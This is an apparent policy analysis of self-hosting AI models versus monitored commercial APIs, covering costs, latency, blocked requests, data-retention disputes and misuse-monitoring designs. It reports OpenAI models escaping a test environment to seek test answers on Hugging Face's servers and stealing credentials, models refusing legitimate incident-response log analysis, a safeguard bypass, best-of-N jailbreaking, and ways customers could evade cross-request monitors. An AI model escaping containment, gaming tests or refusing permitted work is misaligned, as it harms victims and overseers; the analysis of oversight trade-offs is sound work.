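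Qwen3.6 shows the largest gap between API and self-hosting costs, with the API costing 35 times as much as a rented chip, mainly because of the price list that imec used. Alibaba, which makes the model, offered no discount for cached text, so the same files were billed at full price each time. A company could instead have used DeepSeek's API, which solved more of the tasks for $2.13. A rented H200 running Qwen3.6 would cost about the same at November's rent, if the company could keep it fully busy.

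These results come from largely standard settings, and imec expects that tuning could sometimes double a machine's performance. That would help a skilled operator, but hosting companies can also tune their machines and spread the engineers' pay over many more customers.

### Dearer chips and cheaper tokens

For several years, falling GPU rents strengthened the case for self-hosting. The average price of renting an H100 for an hour fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. But by February 2026, H100s available without a long contract had sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that spring that H100 rents had risen 40%, and that demand for AI was also pushing up the price of memory, which anyone building a machine has to buy.

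In November, Sarı found median advertised rental rates of $1.94 an hour for an A100, $3.92 for an H100 and $4.61 for an H200. Advertised rates for an H200 alone ranged from $2.09 to $13.78, depending on the company and configuration.

Advertised rents can also differ from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate for an H100 at $3.53 an hour in mid-October, compared with $2.74 in transactions. Estimates based on advertised prices can make self-hosting look too expensive for a customer who negotiates well. However, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B200 at $9.52 an hour on November 28, well above Sarı's median of $7.99.

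Some API providers have cut their prices. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that series, by about 80% in July, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Axios noted that cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI now charges $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on the newer GPT-6 Luna. A company that expects to recover its hardware costs in 31 months is also assuming that API prices will not fall during that time.

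### Where price moves customers

On these figures, a customer who cares only about price will usually buy from a host rather than run its own machine. But for simple work it may not need to leave its current provider, because it can save money by switching to a cheaper model such as GPT-6 Luna, which costs about as much as gpt-oss-120b does from many hosts.

For hard programming work, imec's results also give little reason to switch. GLM-5.2 solved about as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, but its API cost only 6% less. Using a host saves much more on work of moderate difficulty. DeepSeek's API cost about 8 cents per solved task, against $2.45 for Claude, so a company whose work DeepSeek-V4-Flash can handle would save about 97% without buying or renting chips. The company's prompts would go to DeepSeek, which is both the developer and the host here.

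Self-hosting can still be the cheapest choice for small models. Consumer cards cost far less than data-centre chips, and one card can serve a small team. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimates that an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, would take 8,772 days (about 24 years) to pay for itself at one million tokens a day. At 30 million tokens a day, the same calculation gives about ten months. The saving therefore depends on steady use, but a single department can generate enough.

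A startup described in *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) spent $10–30 a month running a local model, which replaced $88–117 of its $325 monthly bill for commercial AI. It used the local model for simple tasks and kept paying for stronger commercial models, which still made up most of its spending. It also had to build its own monitoring tools, which took engineers away from other work. An hour or two of an engineer's time each month could cancel the saving.

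Steady, heavy use is a stronger exception. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a study of a conversational assistant with a very large user base, estimates that a closed model's API would cost about $6 million a year and self-hosting about $200,000. The lower figure excludes the cost of engineers and model development, but the difference would pay for about 20 engineers at $275,000 each. However, the study compares self-hosting with a closed model's list price, so it does not show how much the company would have saved by using a host.

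Few organizations use AI this heavily. According to imec, the median employee uses about $140 worth of API access a year, while an employee at the 99th percentile uses nearly $90,000 worth. Renting eight B200s for a year at November's median price costs about $560,000, as much as the API use of 4,000 median employees or six at the 99th percentile. The savings from self-hosting are therefore likely to go mostly to a small number of companies, some of which generate a great many tokens.

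People who already own the hardware, such as a company with chips for other work or a person with a gaming computer, can ignore the purchase price and count only electricity and time. Even then, self-hosting can cost more than using an API. At the speed that Pan and colleagues assume, electricity for gpt-oss-120b costs about 15 cents per million tokens, while the cheapest host would charge 11 cents for the same mix. Either amount is trivial for someone who uses a small model only occasionally, so such a person has little financial reason to stay on an API, where a company could see the prompts.

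## Latency, blocked requests and sudden loss of access

Some customers may self-host even when it saves them no money, because they want faster answers, because a provider's safeguards block their work, or because they fear losing a model that someone else can switch off. The last two reasons result from oversight, so stricter oversight could lead some users to self-host, where providers can't monitor them.

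### Where the time goes

Latency has four parts: the time the request and answer take to travel over the network, any wait in a queue until the machine has room, the time to process the prompt before the first token appears, and a little more time for each further token.

> Total delay = network round trip + queueing + prompt processing + (further tokens × time per token)

Engineers often combine the two middle parts as the "time to first token", which is how *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) defines it. This measurement starts when the request reaches the server, so it excludes the network delay that a distant user also experiences.

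Network delay hardly matters for ordinary text work. The table compares a 300-token answer from a distant data centre with one of the same length from a small on-site machine.

| Part of the delay | Distant data centre | Small machine on site |
|---|---|---|
| Network round trip | 0.08 seconds | None |
| Queueing and prompt processing | 0.42 seconds | 0.79 seconds |
| The other 299 tokens | 6.0 seconds | 17.9 seconds |
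| Total | 6.5 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

The figures come from separate tests of different models, so the comparison is rough. The data centre's first-token time is Patil's result for a heavily loaded H100, and its speed of 50 tokens per second is about that of the faster hosts in the slow, cheap group serving gpt-oss-120b. The small machine is two Intel PCs joined by Wi-Fi, on which *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B. The network accounts for about 1% of the data centre's total time. Someone reading along might not notice the difference in speed, since people read about six tokens per second and the PCs produce about 16. A program that needs the whole answer before it can continue would wait three times as long for the PCs as for the data centre.

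Other delays are easy to mistake for network delays. A dedicated test on the two PCs found that the network took 6 milliseconds per token, or 10% of the time. The first measurements had attributed 70% of the time to the network, but they included the time one PC spent waiting for the other to compute.

The network causes most of the delay when every token has to cross it. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a design that runs part of a model locally and the rest on a cloud chip. Each step took 120 milliseconds, including 77 for the network round trip and 16 for the cloud chip. On a normal API, the provider runs the whole model and streams the answer back, so the user waits for the round trip once rather than for every token.

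### Jobs with a deadline

A network delay matters more when the answer is short and has to arrive by a fixed time. If a voice assistant has half a second to start replying, one round trip of 80 milliseconds uses 16% of that. If it calls three companies in turn, to transcribe the speech, write a reply and voice it, the three trips use almost half. A robot that corrects its grip 20 times a second has only 50 milliseconds for each correction, so an 80-millisecond trip is too slow however fast the model is. A factory camera that must reject a faulty part within 100 milliseconds would have 20 milliseconds left after the trip for everything else. A ship or mine without a connection can't use an API.

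Moving the model on site removes the network delay, but the model may still be too slow. Even with an eight-token prompt, the two PCs took 122 milliseconds to produce the first token, which would be too late for both the robot and the camera. Such jobs generally need a smaller, specialized model, and their prompts are unlikely to contain much of use to a misuse investigator.

Some customers can also reduce network delay without self-hosting by choosing a provider or host with a nearby data centre. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) cites measurements in which the delays for a distant cloud and a server near the user often differed by only tens of milliseconds. The company running the nearby server could still read the prompts.

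### Why a small operator can be slower

A small operator usually has fewer, slower chips and less room for bursts of work. Suppose a machine handles one request at a time, each takes ten seconds on average, and the machine is busy 80% of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 40 seconds before work on a request begins. If ten such machines share one queue and are just as busy, the average wait is about two seconds, because one of them is usually about to become free.

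Batching shortens these queues but slows each request, so an operator has to choose between a lower cost per token and faster responses. Even imec's setup of eight B200 GPUs was much slower than Claude.

Small operators also have to fix their own technical problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026) tried to time several models on a Mac Studio desktop computer. One of them, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, gave no usable timings for prompts of about 98,000 tokens or more, even after repeated attempts. Speed is therefore a good reason to self-host for a few specialized jobs, but not for most office work.

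### The attack logs that commercial models blocked

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the model-download site Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The agent then stole credentials and spread to several internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models over commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code.

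Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, stayed on the company's systems. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a later Hugging Face report identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

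The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with its usual safeguards reduced, and they escaped from the test environment to look for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity. However, Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended. A company can fail to notice an attack in time even when it runs the models itself.

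In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a team responding to an attack can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or its account flagged. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that the safeguards had weakened the defence. Delangue's business is built on open models, but Anthropic's own rules support much of his complaint. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block, so by that standard the refusals were probably mistakes.

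Some of those mistakes follow from a deliberate choice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. On July 1, about a week before the attack on Hugging Face began, it also introduced a classifier that flagged harmless coding work more often. The Stack pointed out the timing before anyone had named the models involved. But the new classifier can't be the whole explanation, because Opus refused too.

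Providers have good reason to be cautious, because an intruder whose attack has failed can paste the same commands into a model and ask what went wrong. Loosening the safeguards for everyone would help intruders as well as defenders. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### How far vetted access reaches

Providers can instead check who the defenders are and relax the safeguards only for them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes two such schemes. Project Glasswing gave organizations that secure critical software access to the Mythos models, and the other scheme relaxed safeguards on weaker models for vetted professionals. OpenAI was vetting defenders too. Because these programs were already running, Diana Kelley, security chief at the company Noma Security, overstated the gap when she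 argued after the attack that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards, as SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports. But places were scarce for the strongest models. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just extended Mythos access to more than 200 companies and governments, after two months of lobbying by organizations that wanted it.

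Access has widened considerably since then. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers in early December 2026.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and attack tools | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
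| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Hugging Face's log analysis would fall under the first tier, which is also open to independent researchers with a paid plan. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its own scheme within days of the disclosure. It then extended access through 16 named partners, including IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which can use its models to help their customers respond to attacks (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). The customers don't get access to the models themselves. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for those who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

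These schemes still leave gaps. A defender that applies to Anthropic during an attack could wait two days for a decision, while Hugging Face did the work in hours, so defenders have to apply beforehand. A security firm that works for clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week. For now, organizations using Amazon Bedrock can join only if they have an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company is more cautious with applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access. Approved users may still have some requests blocked by mistake. The scheme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't help a biologist whose legitimate work is blocked.

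Vetted access is clearly better than self-hosting for detecting misuse. The provider knows who the defender is and normally keeps a record of the work, so it could notice if someone stole or abused the account.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

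The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it objected to the recall of a widely used product over a narrow flaw. But Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had worked with Anthropic to align Fable with US interests (Bove, 2026).

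The disruption was probably limited, since few organizations could have come to depend on the model in three days. But ServeTheHome, a computer hardware site, lost a software workflow in which Fable 5 had been making good progress, and found the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8 much less accurate at it. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would do far more damage.

Self-hosting protects against this kind of loss, but not against a change in the law. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A ban might require companies to stop using even the copies they already had.

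Customers can also prepare in easier ways, such as keeping an account with a second provider or using an open-weight model that several hosts offer. The second provider would still monitor the traffic, and a host of the open-weight model could monitor it too.

### Backup plans or lasting moves

The reactions to both events mostly favored backup plans. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but it accepted OpenAI's offer of vetted access to closed models. Kelley recommended a self-hosted model as a backup, not a replacement. During the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every system that could call the two Claude models, reroute it where necessary and record which substitute they used. None of this amounts to a permanent move, although these few public statements don't show what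 thousands of other customers did.

A backup also costs much less than a permanent move. At November's median rent, the eight B200s on which imec ran GLM-5.2 would cost about $1,500 a day, or $7,700 for a five-day emergency, compared with about $560,000 for a year. An organization can test the model once, keep the weights and rent chips only in an emergency, while its everyday work stays with a provider. But chips may be sold out when they're needed, or the organization may not be able to trust its own cloud accounts. The agent that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had stolen cloud credentials.

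An organization that buys hardware for its backup is more likely to move other work onto that hardware, because it has already paid for it. Hugging Face is weak evidence of how often this happens, since it already had the machines, the staff and a commercial interest in open models.

A blocked defender can apply for vetted access and return to a closed model, but a blocked attacker would have to deceive the reviewers, get past the safeguards or steal someone's account. An attacker who can do none of these is more likely to switch permanently to a self-hosted model.

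## Data control and the dispute over keeping customers' prompts

Data control means deciding who can read an organization's prompts and answers, where copies are stored and how long they are kept. Prompts can contain very sensitive material, such as a client's loan file or a lawyer's notes on a case, but providers can monitor for misuse better if they keep that material for a while. Customers' need for control and providers' need to keep data came into open conflict in 2026, after Anthropic told business customers that it would store everything they sent to its strongest models.

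### What each concern requires

The US health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital send patient records to an outside company that signs a contract to protect them. Anthropic signs such contracts for its API, and according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a customer that has one does not also need zero data retention. The contract doesn't cover Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and a hospital that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock needs an agreement with AWS instead. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock and data began to flow to Anthropic, one customer with health data asked whether it now needed a second contract, InfoQ reported. Lacking a contract can stop a hospital from using a model, but the hospital can solve that by signing one, without self-hosting.

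European privacy law similarly lets a company pass personal data to a supplier under contract, but each new supplier means amending agreements, updating the list of companies that handle the data and checking the legal basis for each use. Many customers therefore prefer a cloud company they have already approved.

Banks, law firms and drug companies often have rules about who may see a document. Their own staff have the training and clearance to read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, which a provider's reviewers lack. These rules rarely make self-hosting necessary, because a provider can meet them by preventing its staff from reading the text.

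A contract gives customers less protection from foreign courts, because it cannot override a court order. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, raised this objection to Fable 5's storage rule, and one German user called the rule a deal breaker. Zero data retention reduces this risk, because a company can't hand over prompts it never kept. Customers could also use an open-weight model run by a European host, which could still check prompts for misuse.

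Companies also fear that a provider will learn their methods from their prompts and then compete with them. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in July that customers give AI providers their knowledge as well as their money. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir warned of something similar. Both men have a commercial interest here, since Microsoft hosts open-weight models and Palantir sells software for using AI on a company's own data. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on business customers' data without permission, but customers can't easily check this, and some security experts told Forlini that providers could learn from customers in subtler ways.

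A company with this worry needs a supplier that isn't a rival. That supplier may be a host or a cloud company, but AWS is an awkward choice for a retailer because Amazon is a retailer too. Self-hosting doesn't address another fear that Forlini describes, that an AI agent will publish company data by itself, because an open-weight agent with internet access can do the same.

Only two kinds of customer clearly have to self-host to control their data. The first is an organization whose rules forbid any outside company from processing the data, even briefly in memory, or whose network has no outside connection. The second is a company that does not trust any provider's promises. This second group could be large, since trust is a matter of judgement, but a provider can win back some of these customers by changing its terms.

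### What zero data retention leaves in place

Zero data retention limits what a provider stores, but classifiers can still block a request. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, even for a customer with zero retention.

Some features must also store data to work. Anthropic's batch service, which processes large jobs in the background, keeps data for 29 days, and uploaded files can stay until the customer deletes them. Anthropic does not block these features for customers with zero retention, so a developer can use one without noticing that zero retention doesn't cover it. AWS has a stricter setting under which it does not write prompts or answers to lasting storage or share them with the model's developer.

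For detection, the main cost of zero retention is that the provider loses the history it needs to recognize misuse spread over many requests.

### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and answers for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability be stored for 30 days. The rule affected organizations that had zero retention. It changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

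Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* illustrates the reason for keeping prompts with "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A single version may look like an odd question, but a few hundred together are hard to mistake for anything but an attack. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

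Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), a research firm's advice to clients, warned that the retention rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out. Both points applied only to traffic to the new models. Fable 5 rejected an organization's requests until someone there turned on storage, which could be done for one workspace while the others kept zero retention.

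The switch was easy to miss on AWS. According to InfoQ, it went live in the same minute as the models, with no warning to security teams. AWS let companies block it company-wide, but mentioned this only in a subsection of its documentation. Security tools that monitored the usual Bedrock logs would not have detected the change.

Forrester also linked the 30-day period to a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested that officials might see customers' data. The order concerned models, so the matching number of days is weak evidence that officials might see that data.

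Accounts differ on how angry customers were. An adviser whose firm works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" and that the industry "totally rejected" the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a milder account, in which companies generally understood the rule's purpose but many, particularly in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use under it.

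In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the rule would probably be unpopular and could seriously harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". But it called the rule essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted the passage the following week, when it became clear that OpenAI would not adopt a similar rule.

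### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's revision

On August 19, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI noted that some recent models had come with storage requirements that many organizations could not accept, an obvious reference to Anthropic.

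OpenAI did not dispute Anthropic's technical argument. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, told reporters that risks often emerge only over several interactions. The companies disagreed about who had to hold the text while software compared it.

On September 1, Anthropic changed course and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts. Until the system was ready, it offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic also cut the price of reusing already processed text by 75% that day.

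The data retention requirement remained the default, and Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Some coverage overstated how far Anthropic had relaxed the rule, including CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The temporary exception covered only the Fable models and, in general, only a customer's internal business applications. A company that used Fable to build a product for outsiders needed separate terms. Anthropic still applied its real-time classifiers and could withdraw the exception in response to misuse.

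### What had shipped by early December

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible organizations as a public beta about twelve weeks after announcing it. Bonifacic (2026) reported the launch on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Customers keep their prompts in storage they rent from a cloud company, although Bonifacic describes it as their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, lists Amazon's and Google's storage services as the options and says support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

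The rollout on Amazon Bedrock looks less complete. AWS promises eligible customers zero retention until December 31, 2026, and 30-day retention after that. Its documentation lists customer-held keys and storage as planned features. Some Bedrock customers may therefore spend four months using Fable models with no monitoring across requests.

OpenAI had said it would begin rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical paper in September. As of early December, there was no clear public sign of either. OpenAI may have extended its tests privately, but outsiders still have to judge the system largely from the August post. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted at the time that the technical details were not public.

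### How the two designs work

Under both designs, software examines many requests together and the customer's staff investigate what it finds. The designs differ mainly in what the provider learns.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | The customer's own cloud storage | Systems the customer controls, or OpenAI's storage |
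| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the software reads | A rolling window of prompts and answers, of unstated length | Related requests and answers, over an unstated period |
| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" containing no prompts or answers | The full alert |
| What the provider receives | No text for its staff to read; whether it gets a record of the alert is unclear | The type and severity of the risk |
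| Who reviews a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account |

Anthropic's software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Customers can separately turn on their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves that company's systems, so Anthropic has an even smaller role. OpenAI's staff still review suspected images of child sexual abuse, which US law requires the company to report.

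Even when customers hold the encryption keys, the provider's software must decrypt their text before analyzing it. The provider promises that its employees can't read the text, but customers must trust that promise unless they can inspect the system.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a summary of a talk by an OpenAI engineer, Tetali names some techniques that could help. Confidential computing keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running. A customer could then release its keys only to a program it had approved. But each software update would need a new check, and Tetali lists updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. It is unclear from the summary whether Private Safety Processing uses these techniques.

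Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but hard to verify. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, he said the dispute was about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to receive the alert. A week later, Anthropic announced a design that gives the customer both the case and the alert. Based on the published descriptions, OpenAI's staff would now learn more about a suspicious customer than Anthropic's would.

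### Stolen keys and dishonest employees

Both designs suit a customer that wants to stop the misuse. If someone steals a key, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, software that compares requests over time could detect that a key previously used for invoices was now being used to write attack code. Anthropic might have to ask whether this was an authorized test, but the customer can quickly tell and cancel the key if it wasn't.

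Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers must now provide the staff to handle alerts. A large bank has people watching for alerts around the clock. A smaller firm may not read them until the next morning, too late to stop intruders as fast as the ShinyHunters affiliates. OpenAI can still act on an alert itself, which could help when the customer is slow to respond.

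A customer whose key is stolen may also have little reason to help the thief's other victims, and can cancel the key without telling anyone. Anthropic contacted victims in the ShinyHunters case, but under its new design its staff would have no text they could use to identify them. The customer could find the victims' names in its own logs, though neither company's announcement mentions a duty to warn them.

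An employer is also well placed to investigate a dishonest employee. It knows who uses each account, what their job is and whether a manager approved the work, while the provider may see only a company account. The arrangement fails if the dishonest employee handles the alerts or controls the storage.

AI agents that exceed their instructions are another good fit. If an agent breaks into an internal database that its user never asked it to access, the company that owns the database will want to know.

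### When the customer is the wrongdoer

The platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude shows the weakness. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a real-time classifier could still block a request like the one about the chikungunya virus, but Anthropic found the platform because its investigators looked further. If the operator had been using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with automated review only, the alert from the stored text would have gone to the operator.

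OpenAI could respond somewhat better to such a customer. It would receive an alert, perhaps marked as a severe biological risk, and could suspend the account. But unless the operator chose to share the requests, OpenAI's staff could not read them to find out who the scientists were or what they had already learned. A ban without that knowledge is easier to evade, and this operator returned within days even after Anthropic had investigated.

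A dishonest customer could also learn to avoid alerts by running the same task in several ways and then using only the versions that didn't produce one. Help Net Security criticizes Anthropic for not stating how long its rolling window is, since customers can't work out what an attacker might hide by spacing out requests. The complaint is fair, but publishing the length would also show dishonest customers how long to wait between requests.

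A customer that stores the text and holds the keys might delete records or withdraw access before the software reads them. A provider could respond by refusing service whenever its monitoring loses access, but neither company says in its announcement what happens in that case.

The damage is limited because both systems are open only to eligible organizations, and OpenAI's does not cover consumer plans. Many of the people Anthropic has exposed, such as the lone consultant in Mali and the fake-news producer in Bangladesh, would probably not have qualified. The main concern is companies that look respectable enough to qualify, such as a surveillance contractor, a firm that works for a hostile government or a reseller with unknown users. How much misuse the new designs hide therefore depends heavily on how carefully providers check applicants.

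### Links between customers

Software that reads each customer's data separately can miss an attacker who uses several customers' keys. In the earlier example, an intruder's five requests, seen together, gave about even odds that the account was an intruder's. If the intruder divides those requests among keys stolen from three companies, two companies see two requests each and the third sees one. The odds are then about 1 to 1,000 at the first two and 1 to 10,000 at the third, too low for any of them to raise an alarm.

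Zero retention covers only prompts and answers, so a provider can still find some links between customers by comparing account details, payment records, request times and volume of use. OpenAI could also compare alerts, and might notice the same type of risk at three customers in one afternoon. Anthropic could do this only if it keeps a record of the alerts it sends out. A cloud company that runs the monitoring could compare its own customers, but not another cloud's.

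Similar wording or a shared target is much harder to find without the text. A provider could keep a short code computed from each prompt, which would reveal exact copies without storing the words. That would work against malware that always sends the same prompt, as HONESTCUE did, but changing a single word would produce a different code. Neither company has said it does this.

Anthropic says effective detection requires comparing data "across time and accounts", but it has not said whether the new system can compare accounts from different customers. The 30-day rule made such comparisons possible, and they are more likely to have been limited under the new system than anything else the rule allowed.

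### Did competition weaken oversight?

There is good evidence that commercial pressure led Anthropic to give up some of its oversight. In August it called the storage rule essential, but it made exceptions less than three weeks after a rival declined to adopt the rule. It presented the September changes as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Until the beta opened, eligible customers could use some of the strongest models available with checks only on single requests, even though Anthropic had said such checks were not enough.

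OpenAI's announcement can't be the whole cause, because work on Anthropic's new system must have begun well before August 19. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, and eight members of a group representing the largest US banks had spent months on it. The banks' objections would have mattered even if OpenAI had copied the rule, but a rival that offered zero retention gave them an alternative.

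The argument that the revision kept customers on monitored APIs relies largely on customers' statements. Munish Kumar Sharma, security chief at the bank Wells Fargo, said that his teams can use the models because the bank keeps custody of the logs while Anthropic runs the detection. Wells Fargo had helped design the system, and Anthropic published his praise. His statement also doesn't show that the bank would otherwise have run its own model. A customer that rejected the June rule could stay on an older Claude model with zero retention or go to OpenAI, and either way a provider would still have checked its requests.

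Self-hosting was the hardest alternative. Forlini found companies discussing "sovereign AI", meaning control over the chips, cloud systems and models they depend on. Rob Gregory, security chief at the advisory firm Optiv, told her that companies that bring AI in-house are "trading control for responsibility". These interviews show that the storage rule made self-hosting more attractive, but they don't show how many companies switched to it.

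Whether oversight fell also depends on the point of comparison. Before June, Anthropic stored no history for customers with zero retention and checked their requests one at a time. Under the new system, software can compare these customers' requests over time, so they are monitored more than they were in May. The new system provides less monitoring than the June rule did only for customers who would have accepted that rule.

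Suppose 100 large customers each suffer one serious case of misuse a year that can be detected only by comparing many requests. Under the June rule, 40 of them accept storage, and Anthropic's reviewers catch half of those customers' cases, or 20. Under the new system, 90 customers join and their own staff review the alerts. If the staff catch 40% of the cases at those 90 customers, the total rises to 36. The new system would catch fewer cases than the June rule only if customers' staff were less than about 44% as effective as Anthropic's reviewers.

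Although these numbers are invented, they show why the revision could plausibly increase the detection of stolen keys and dishonest employees. But if the customers themselves are responsible for the misuse, their own reviews would catch almost nothing, and each such customer that switched from Anthropic's storage to its own would reduce detection.

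## How much use has moved off monitored APIs

In surveys, most large companies report that they have moved some AI work out of the public cloud, meaning the computers that firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent to anyone. Traffic counts suggest that most business use of language models still goes to closed models, where a provider or cloud company can check it for misuse. Neither source measures self-hosting directly. Both findings can be true because the surveys count companies that have moved any work, while the traffic counts measure how much work each kind of model does.

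### Surveys on leaving the public cloud

Virtualization Review's *Global Survey* reports that 66% of respondents to a study published in August 2026 by Cloudera, a data software company, had moved AI workloads out of the public cloud. A workload is a program or job together with the data it needs. Cloudian (2026), a storage company, reported a figure of 79% in March. *Cloud repatriation* (Posey, Thompson and Schweizer, 2021) describes an older survey by 451 Research, which covered workloads of every kind and found 48%.

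| | Cloudera | Cloudian | 451 Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | June 2026 | February 2026 | June–July 2021 |
| Respondents | 1,500 data and cloud specialists in nine countries, mostly at companies with at least 1,000 employees | 203 people with authority over their organization's AI strategy, spending or infrastructure | More than 600 organizations with their own or leased data-centre space |
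| Who paid | Cloudera | Cloudian | 451 Research, for its own research series |
| What they had done | Moved AI workloads from the public cloud to their own premises or a private cloud in the past 12 months | Moved some AI workloads out of the public cloud, with no period stated | Moved any workload from the largest cloud companies to any other place in the past 12 months |
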